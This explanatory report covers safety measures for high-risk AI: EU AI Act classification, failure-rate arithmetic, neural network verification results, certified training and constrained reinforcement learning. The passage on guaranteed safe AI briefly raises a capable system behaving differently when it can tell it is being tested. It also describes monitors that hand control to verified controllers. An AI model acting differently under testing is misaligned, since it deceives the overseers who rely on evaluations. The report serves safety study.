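# Specialised architectures, constrained training and use limits for high-risk AI

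## High-risk uses, the three kinds of measure, and how failure is counted

A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can kill, injure or seriously wrong people, for example by refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it. Besides building a better system, engineers and regulators can reduce that harm with three kinds of measure. An architecture restriction limits what the system is made of. Constrained training makes the system learn under a safety condition. A use limit confines the system to certain places, tasks, users or conditions.

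*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A measure can therefore succeed by making harm rarer or milder. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. For example, people accept more risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

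### The legal category

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes high-risk AI a legal category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. The Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways a system can qualify. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

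According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, the list has eight areas:

- biometrics, including emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, among them welfare benefits, credit scoring and emergency dispatch
- law enforcement
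- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider decides whether this exemption applies, but must document the decision and register the system. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The classification therefore depends on a system's purpose and its potential effects on people, and does not indicate how often the system fails.

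The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original timetable, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of that update, they had published one of the standards, on quality management. If a provider put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply to it only once the provider significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

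The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. Products in Section A must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly, while products in Section B are subject to only a limited set of its articles, and the substantive requirements have to come through the sector's own law. The European Union also obliged the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

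### One emergency brake, three kinds of measure

Motor vehicles also belong to Section B, where their approval rules are entries 18 and 19 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. An automatic emergency brake monitors the road ahead and stops the car if a collision is imminent and the driver does not react. Its purpose is to prevent injury, so it fits the Act's definition of a safety component. A component without that purpose can also fit the definition if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a lane assistant that is sold as a convenience but could steer a car into a collision.

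Suppose the brake relies on a neural network, a model whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters adjusted during training. The network takes in the camera image and outputs the probability that a person or vehicle is in the car's path. It can make an error called a miss, which leaves the car heading for a pedestrian, or a false alarm, which makes the car brake hard on a clear road with traffic behind it.

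An architecture restriction is a limit built into the system's structure. The designer could add a radar and a short fixed rule that divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is closing on it. If the obstacle is 20 metres away and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, two seconds remain before impact. When the result falls below a chosen threshold, the rule applies the brakes whatever the network's output. An engineer can read and check the whole rule, which nobody can do with the network. The designer could instead make the network small enough for a mathematical proof about its behaviour to be feasible. However, the rule may brake for a metal sign that a good camera model would have recognised as harmless, and a small network may recognise less than a large one.

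Constrained training changes what a network learns without changing its structure. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a single number that adds up the errors on the training examples. A network can therefore improve its score by missing a few more pedestrians if it also raises many fewer false alarms. With a constraint, the engineer considers only networks that miss at most, say, one pedestrian in 10,000 examples, and looks for the one with the lowest false-alarm rate. The term also covers withholding material that a model should not learn from, or penalising behaviour it should not acquire. In each case the engineer can check the condition on the training data, but this does not establish whether it will still hold on the road.

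The maker could also impose a use limit, such as restricting automatic braking to speeds below 80 km/h because a false alarm on a motorway might cause a pile-up. The limit is enforced if the software disables the function above that speed, and advisory if the handbook only tells drivers to switch it off on motorways. An advisory limit works only to the extent that drivers follow it. Both kinds of limit sacrifice the protection that automatic braking would have provided at higher speeds.

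### Why ordinary testing falls short

Safety engineers traditionally specify requirements, design each part to meet them, test the parts against them and then test the assembled whole. This works well when a program's behaviour follows from written instructions. A learned network gets its behaviour from data, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a person pushing a bicycle". Testers cannot trace a missed detection to a faulty instruction, and reviewers cannot find gaps in what the network has learned by reading its parameters.

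The requirements are also incomplete. Nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look, including people in costume or half hidden behind a van, which is a large part of why designers use machine learning. The training data then substitute for the missing specification, often poorly. Many projects reuse data gathered for another purpose, the National Academies observe, and camera images have so many pixels that every image is far from every other, which makes it hard to define the situations a dataset covers. A brake can also cause harm when no part is broken, if the situation is beyond its abilities. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that hazard because methods that look for faults would overlook it.

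Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those it meets in use. For example, a braking system trained in a dry climate may meet snow, or a kind of scooter that reached the streets after data collection ended. The National Academies committee holds that a learned model should not be trusted on inputs its training data does not cover, and adds that existing methods have difficulty recognising such inputs. Deliberate interference is a harsher case, and an image classifier's average score on ordinary photographs does not show how vulnerable it is. In one of the committee's examples, a classifier labels a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after changes too small for a person to see.

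The committee notes that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas safety standards, which grade systems by "safety integrity level", allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. It judges that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close that gap. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is for errors per image and the second is for failures of a whole subsystem. An automatic braking system processes many images of the same pedestrian and can recover from an error in one. But the gap is so large that the difference in units hardly changes the conclusion, particularly because a network that misses a pedestrian in one image is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next.

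### Rates, reductions and prices

A failure rate is the number of harmful errors per case, per hour or per mile, and it means little without its unit. To judge a measure, an analyst needs the failure rate without it (r₀) and with it (r₁). The absolute reduction is r₀ − r₁. The relative reduction is that difference as a share of the starting rate, (r₀ − r₁)/r₀.

In an invented example, cars without the brake have four rear-end collisions per million miles and cars with it have two. The relative reduction is 50%, and the absolute reduction is two collisions per million miles, or one collision avoided for every 500,000 miles of driving. If the starting rate were four per *billion* miles, a brake that halved it would have the same relative reduction but would avoid only one collision in 500 million miles. The relative reduction describes how well the measure works against its target, but the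 absolute reduction is the figure to weigh against its cost.

A brake's measured benefit depends on which failures the analyst counts. If rear-end collisions make up a quarter of all collisions, a brake that halves them cuts the total by only 12.5%. The measured benefit depends just as much on which cars the analyst compares. Last year's model without the brake may also have had worse headlights, and buyers who pay extra for the brake may already be more careful drivers. Either difference would make the brake look better than it is.

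A measure also has drawbacks, which reports of its success can obscure. It may reduce accuracy, for example by causing extra false alarms. It may reduce access, as when a use limit keeps a helpful system from people who would have benefited. Or, when a system may abstain and pass cases to a person, it may reduce coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself. For example, a model might read 10,000 X-rays and get 100 wrong, a failure rate of 1%. If it is allowed to abstain, it might hand the 2,000 hardest to doctors and make 20 errors on the remaining 8,000, a rate of 0.25%. That is a relative reduction of 75%. But if the doctors get 60 of the hard ones wrong, the hospital has 80 errors instead of 100, and the reduction for patients is 20%.

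### What a clean test record is worth

Testers often report that a system completed some number of trials without a failure. The system's true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation called the rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with such a record.

Let *p* be the true probability of failure in one trial. The chance of passing a single trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

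(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* trials would occur less than one time in twenty. A thousand clean trials therefore bound the failure rate at 3/1,000, or 0.3%. That is weak assurance for a brake, which could still fail in up to three of every thousand emergencies. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so the same bound then requires about 47,000 trials.

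Failure rates as low as those in established engineering soon become impractical to demonstrate by testing alone. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, equivalent to one person flying daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 27 million trials without a failure, and demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take three billion.

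Even these totals assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. A thousand video frames from one drive are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Trials in dry weather cannot bound the failure rate in snow. When the maker retrains the network, the count for the new version, strictly speaking, restarts at zero. For rare, serious failures, this arithmetic is the main practical reason to look beyond testing to measures whose effect can be established by other means.

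### The kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, which no number of trials can do. However, it holds only for the property specified and the model of the world it assumes, so a proof that the brake responds to every obstacle the radar reports does not cover obstacles the radar misses. In simulation, engineers can crash the car thousands of times without hurting anyone and count failures that would be intolerable on a road, although the counts are only as accurate as the simulator. Tests on recorded cases use real inputs with known outcomes. Because a recording does not change in response to the car's actions, these tests cannot show what the driver behind would have done had the brake acted sooner.

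Attack tests search for the worst case instead of the average one. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one shows only that these attackers found nothing with the methods and time they had. Trials compare people or cases with and without a measure. Random assignment gives the best grounds for crediting the measure with the difference, but few trials are large enough to detect rare harms. Field records cover enough cases to detect them, in real weather and with real users, but the groups being compared may differ in ways other than the measure.

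Compliance records show whether companies and users kept to a limit. The limit cannot prevent harm unless they do, but the records do not measure how much harm it prevented. Reliability statistics combine the failure rates of separate safeguards to estimate the failure rate of the whole system. This estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst does not know how often the safeguards fail together.

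## Mathematical proof: networks built or trained to be verifiable

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a property for every input in a stated set. The engineer has to specify the property exactly, and a computer has to be able to bound the network's behaviour in reasonable time. Designers can choose a structure that makes the proof easy, or train the network so that a proof is likely to succeed.

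### How a verifier works

The engineer first states the input set and the property to prove. For an emergency brake, the input set might be every image that differs only slightly, in each pixel, from a given photograph of a pedestrian, and the property might be that the network's pedestrian score stays above the braking threshold. A program called a verifier then uses bound propagation, which means it works through the network layer by layer and computes the lowest and highest value that each part can output.

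Many networks are built from a simple unit, the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Consider a network with one input *x*, one such unit and one output *y*:

*h* = ReLU(2*x* − 1)

*y* = 1 − 3*h*

Suppose the property is that *y* stays above zero whenever *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that range, 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so *h* lies between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying by −3 and adding 1 puts *y* between 0.4 and 1. This proves the property for every *x* in the range without testing any individual values.

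These bounds are exact. In larger networks, simple bounds are usually too wide because the calculation treats quantities that depend on each other as if they were independent. For example, if *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) and *x* is between −1 and 1, *y* is always zero. But the interval calculation bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, so it places *y* anywhere between −1 and 1. Those limits are valid because they contain the true output, but they are too loose to confirm even that *y* is below 0.5.

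The verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here it can split on whether the unit is on or off. When *x* is positive, the unit is on and ReLU(*x*) = *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* = 0. When *x* is negative, the unit is off and *y* = 0 − 0 = 0. This works if the verifier stores each unit's output as a formula in *x*, as the best current tools do, instead of a bare interval. In a real network, the verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case, finds an input that breaks the property (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

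Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds settle most of these cases without any splitting, but they don't eliminate the worst case. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that exact verification is NP-hard, which means every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

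### Structures that guarantee a property

Some architecture restrictions make the search unnecessary. A lender might want a credit score that never falls because an applicant's income rises, a property known as monotonicity. An engineer can guarantee this by requiring the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, to be non-negative on every path from income to the score. A rise in income then cannot lower any value in the first layer. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so for every possible applicant, the rise in income cannot lower any value in the later layers or the final score.

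Guaranteeing monotonicity this way restricts how the score can behave. With ReLU units and non-negative weights, the score can respond to income only in a straight line or ever more steeply. It cannot level off, although a lender may well believe that income matters less above a certain point. Other kinds of unit avoid this problem, but whichever units it uses, a network can satisfy the monotonicity rule and still score most applicants wrongly.

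Another restriction limits how fast the output can change. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *L* if, for any two inputs,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* |*x* − *x*′|

Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference gives an upper limit on *L* for the whole network. In the small network above, those factors are 2 and 3, and the ReLU never stretches a difference, so *L* is at most 6. The output at *x* = 0.5 is 1, and moving *x* by 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.6, to 0.4, the same bound as before.

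A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the top score leads the next by a margin *m*, and no score can change by more than *L* per unit of change in the input, then no input change smaller than *m*/(2*L*) can alter the answer. The 2 is needed because the top score could fall while the next one rises. This radius is often too small to be useful in an ordinary network because the layers' factors multiply. Ten layers that can each double a difference give an *L* of 1,024. Designers therefore limit each layer's factor to 1, which makes the network less able to give different answers to inputs that look nearly alike.

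Both limits hold on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, so distribution shift cannot break them. But they guarantee only the direction or speed of a response, which is not enough to meet most safety requirements.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test case for verifying richer properties is ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a very large table. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that researchers then compressed an early version of the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU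 units in six layers and uses the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to score five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no action.

Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. When researchers first ran them in 2017, a check took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, the latest round of an annual contest for verifiers, each tool had 116 seconds per check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 checks and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The contest also included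 50 checks of monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample in every one. Ordinary training evidently had not made these networks monotonic, though good collision avoidance may not require it.

Each of the 186 checks concerns one piece of advice at one moment. But whether the aircraft collide depends on a minute or more of advice and movement, and Bak and Tran set out to verify that whole process. They started from every possible near collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards to find the earlier positions from which the networks' advice could lead there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. They also assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, and an intruder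 that flies straight at constant speed.

The proof failed because the search found collisions, usually within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was moving clear of an intruder coming from behind, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path. Some of these failures would have been hard to find with random simulation. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

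Bak and Tran then narrowed the conditions to an aircraft's own speed of between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and proved the rounded version safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision. A designer could enforce such a proved range as a use limit, but this one would have little practical value because the system is meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards, and the proved range begins above the cruising speed of an airliner.

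A design from the German Aerospace Center avoids the search by making the input set finite. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with simplified open-source relatives of the ACAS systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical avoidance. They ran a network on every point of the input grid and stored the original table's answer wherever the network's differed. In use, the system checks these corrections first and runs the network only if none applies. In the best designs the network matches at least 97% of the table's entries, and with the corrections the output matches the table at every grid point. The result is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal avoidance and more than ten times smaller for vertical.

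The guarantee is only that the compressed version matches the table. If the table contains bad advice for some situation, the compressed version will give the same bad advice. Scale is also a problem, because the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than these prototypes.

### The reach of verifiers in 2026

ACAS Xu networks are tiny by current standards. The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 checks on networks for tasks such as image recognition, malware detection and power-grid control. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

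The 94% is not an estimate for networks in general, because entrants vote on which problems go into the main track and some proposers simplified their networks so that verifiers could handle them.

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Some of these covered changes to only one pixel, while others covered changes to the whole image. Architecture also affects how difficult a network is to verify. The contest included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models. They had only around 70,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of their 200 properties. Transformers multiply together quantities that depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to compute.

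Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. These may be correct, but the test's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so the test was unlikely to expose false proofs. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one such answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The reliability of a reported proof therefore depends on the verifier's code. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output their proofs in full so that a separate program can check them.

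The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16. Researchers also lack a suitable property to prove about them, because there is no agreed way to express "does not help with a crime" as numerical limits.

### Training a network to be provable

A verifier can fail to prove that a network behaves well, even when it does, because the bounds it computes are too loose. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that any network can be closely approximated by one that simple interval bounds are enough to verify, but that second network may have to be exponentially large. Certified training aims to produce a network of ordinary size that simple bounds can also verify.

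Instead of the ordinary loss, certified training aims to minimise the worst loss that any small change to a training example could cause. For an example *x* with correct label *y*, and changes of at most ε to each input value, that worst loss is

max ℒ(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ with |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ ε

Computing the exact worst loss for changes within ε is as hard as verification. Adversarial training estimates this loss by attacking the network during training, but the estimate can be too low, and a stronger attack may succeed later. Certified training instead uses bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the loss. If that limit is low enough, no change within ε can alter the network's answer. Training to reduce the limit also pushes the network towards weights that keep the propagated bounds narrow.

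Engineers phase this demand in by minimising κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (upper bound on the worst loss), lowering κ from 1 towards 0 while ε grows to its final size. More recent methods combine the upper bound with the loss under attack, which recovers some of the accuracy lost by training on the upper bound alone.

Researchers judge these networks by their standard accuracy and certified accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change within ε alters the answer. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six networks trained this way. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the more varied TinyImageNet. At an ε of 2/255, each colour value in the image can change by up to two steps on a scale of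 255, which a viewer would hardly notice.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
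| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first row means that no attack limited to changes of 2/255 can cause an error on more than 34% of the test images, a guarantee that testing with attacks could not establish. But the network also gets 16% of the unaltered images wrong, whereas an ordinarily trained network can get fewer than 5% wrong. Certified training therefore more than triples the error rate on unaltered images. At 8/255 the network misclassifies 43% of them, which rules it out for almost any high-risk use.

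Computing time is also a constraint. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out without a result. The wide network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than its narrower counterpart, but it may be more robust, because it has more than twice as many undecided images. If all of those were safe, 75% of its answers would withstand any permitted change, compared with at most 73% for the narrower network.

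Progress has been slower than the research literature suggested. Kaulen and colleagues gave four certified training methods the same automated search for good settings. At 8/255 the oldest methods performed about as well as the newest, with only marginal gains since the technique was introduced. Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, every method performed worse, so earlier publications had overstated performance. Their main comparison also used the test images to choose settings, so the figures in the table may somewhat overstate performance.

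The proofs also cover only small changes around particular images. Distribution shift, such as snow or a new camera angle, changes an image by far more than 2/255. On a new image, a verifier can show that the network's answer is stable, but not that the answer is right.

### Proof as a basis for advanced AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of much more capable systems on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification states the property the system must satisfy. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee could be, for example, a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

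The case for this approach is that testing is weak. A highly capable system will meet situations its testers never imagined, and it might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Some failures could be too serious to learn from afterwards. A proof does not depend on a sample of past behaviour. Bak and Tran's analysis has the same three components on a small scale, with equations of flight as the world model, the absence of near collisions as the specification and the backward search as the verifier. The analysis exposed failures that millions of simulated encounters could easily have missed.

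The main objection is that a verifier cannot establish that the world model matches reality or that the specification captures what people want. The equations of flight are well understood, but no comparable equations exist for how a patient, a market or a crowd will respond to an AI system's actions. Learning the model from data does not remove the difficulty. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or predicted dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

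One reply is that the world model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what might happen. Even if the model is inaccurate, the guarantee holds as long as what actually happens stays within that range. But the range is hard to choose. If it includes an intruder that is faster than the aircraft and deliberately steers towards it, no advice can guarantee separation. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight may succeed, but it will not cover a pilot who turns.

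*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analysed from the outset, and correct them with experience. It points to methods for measuring how far such a model departs from its environment. This would help when conditions change gradually. However, an error measured on past experience is a statistical estimate, so distribution shift could again invalidate the guarantee.

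A more modest reply is to stop trying to prove the large model safe. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) judge that verifying such models directly faces severe problems of scale and specification. They would keep the large model out of direct control, verify the smaller components and interfaces around it, and treat the world model as fallible. An interface should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and a monitor should be able to hand control to a simpler, verified controller. This is the most practical of the three replies because it needs only proofs of a size that verifiers can already manage. But it protects against fewer harms, since a monitor must be able to recognise them. It would cover a collision course, for example, but not persuasive, false medical advice.

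Recent progress in AI theorem proving weakens one practical reason to doubt that proof could ever cover large systems, which was the shortage of people able to write formal proofs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how AI systems now take part in mathematical discovery and often produce formal proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the system that found such a proof, because the checker is a separate program. Vibecheck's second place indicates that AI can also write competitive verifiers.

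A better prover cannot prove something false, and 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties are false. It also does not ensure that the statement is the right one. Levine gives the example of a tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A mathematician can notice this by reading the statement closely, but engineers have to observe the world to find out whether a world model is right. A faster prover could have produced Bak and Tran's result for fast aircraft in less than 32 minutes, but the result would still assume that the intruder flies straight.

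## Simulation experiments: constrained reinforcement learning and shields

The aircraft networks that Bak and Tran analysed copy a table of advice that engineers computed in advance. When engineers cannot compute such a table, they often let a system learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its total reward. The agent learns that an action is harmful by trying it, and it will keep taking harmful actions after training if they raise its reward.

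Constrained training limits the harm a policy may do while it earns its reward. A shield is an architectural restriction that blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the agent takes it.

### Reward under a cost limit

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, which describes an environment as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, a second number that records harm, such as one point for every moment a robot spends in a danger zone. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a search for the policy π that solves

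maximise *J*_R(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*

Here *J*_R(π) is the expected total reward in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). *J*_C(π) is the expected total cost, and *d* is the limit on that cost.

The most common solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. It combines reward and cost in one formula,

*L*(π, λ) = *J*_R(π) − λ(*J*_C(π) − *d*)

where λ, which cannot be negative, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. The first holds λ fixed and adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do. The second runs the new policy, measures its average cost and corrects the price by a small step η:

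λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*_C(π) − *d*))

The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 per episode and incurs a cost of 40, the slow one earns 6 and incurs a cost of 10, and the cost limit is 25. The Lagrangian method subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. The fast policy then scores 10 − 40λ and the slow one 6 − 10λ, so they tie when λ is 4/30, or about 0.13. When λ is lower, the fast policy scores higher and exceeds the limit, so λ rises until the slow policy scores higher, and then λ falls again. Training can therefore swing back and forth across the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method often violates limits during training, because λ may be too low at the time, and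 that it is sensitive to λ's starting value.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published in 2017, applies the limit to each update directly. It considers only policies close to the current one, π_k, estimates how each would change the reward and the cost, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward for which

*J*_C(π_k) + estimated change in cost ≤ *d*

The estimates are approximate, so an update can take the agent past the limit. If they were exact, an agent that began within the limit would stay within it throughout training. Hazra and colleagues add that CPO needs a lot of computation and that its approximation errors can hurt performance.

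### What an average limit permits

CPO works differently from the Lagrangian method but has the same goal. In the robot example, the best permitted solution is to be fast in half of the episodes and slow in the other half, which gives an average reward of 8 and an average cost of exactly 25. The fast episodes each have a cost of 40, which is 60% over the limit, while the slow ones are more cautious than the limit requires. A policy with a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the others would also comply.

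*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) treats this as a basic defect of the standard formulation. An average limit suits harm that accumulates, such as wear on a machine, but not harm that a single bad episode can cause, such as a crash.

Their remedy is to constrain only the excess. If *C* is the cost of one episode and *b* is the budget, the condition becomes

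E[max(*C* − *b*, 0)] ≤ 0

A low-cost episode can no longer offset a high-cost one. The fast policy exceeds a budget of 25 by 15, and the equal mix exceeds it by 7.5 on average, so only the slow policy meets the condition. The robot's reward falls from 8 to 6. To make the condition learnable, Moghimi and Ávila Pires also give the policy a running total of the cost, so that it can act more carefully as the budget runs out.

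### Results on simulated robots

The standard test bed for these methods is Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots and tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes 20 basic navigation tasks, in which robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged walker reach goals, press buttons, push boxes or circle an area. Touching an obstacle or entering a hazard zone adds to the cost. In six velocity tasks, the robot earns reward by running but incurs cost if it runs too fast. The cost limit is 25 per episode, so a robot can do some harm and still stay within the limit.

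Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained methods with PPO, a widely used algorithm with no constraint. The table covers three of the eight: the plain Lagrangian method, a version that uses a PID controller (a standard control-engineering device) to steady the penalty for violating the constraint, and CPO. Rewards are averages across tasks, shown as a share of PPO's reward.

| Method | Navigation tasks within limit | Navigation reward | Velocity tasks within limit | Velocity reward |
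|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 6 | 100% |
| Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 36% | 5 of 6 | 55% |
| Lagrangian with PID | 9 of 20 | 30% | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 67% | 6 of 6 | 54% |

On the velocity tasks, the Lagrangian method cut the average cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Much of the drop in reward was unavoidable, because the robot is rewarded for running fast, which the constraint forbids.

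Navigation was harder, partly because the layouts are random. The plain Lagrangian method stayed within the limit on 14 tasks, and none of the eight methods did so on more. But on six of those tasks it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward, so it largely failed at the task itself. CPO earned more reward but broke the limit on 12 tasks. Its average reward is also somewhat inflated by four tasks where it earned more than PPO, possibly because it builds on a different base algorithm.

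Newer methods do better. Moghimi and Ávila Pires kept the average cost below 25 on all 22 tasks they tried. They earned more reward than every baseline on the 16 navigation tasks and matched or beat the baselines on the six velocity tasks. They also measured how often single episodes exceeded the limit in a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals past hazards. With a constraint on the average, the mean cost was 24.4, but 36.4% of episodes exceeded the limit, and those episodes averaged a cost of 46. With the constraint on the excess, 9.4% of episodes exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 31. The share of episodes over the limit was 74% lower in relative terms, and the reward was 2% lower.

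Training a separate policy for this one budget gave stricter compliance but a larger loss of reward. The change of constraint cut the share of episodes over the limit from 32.6% to 0.7%, and the reward fell by 18%. In principle the new constraint allows no episode to exceed the limit, but training satisfies it only approximately, so a few still did.

### How a shield works

Constraints of this kind act on the policy only during training, so they don't stop a trained policy from choosing badly in a situation it learned poorly. A shield checks every action, during training and afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes how to build one.

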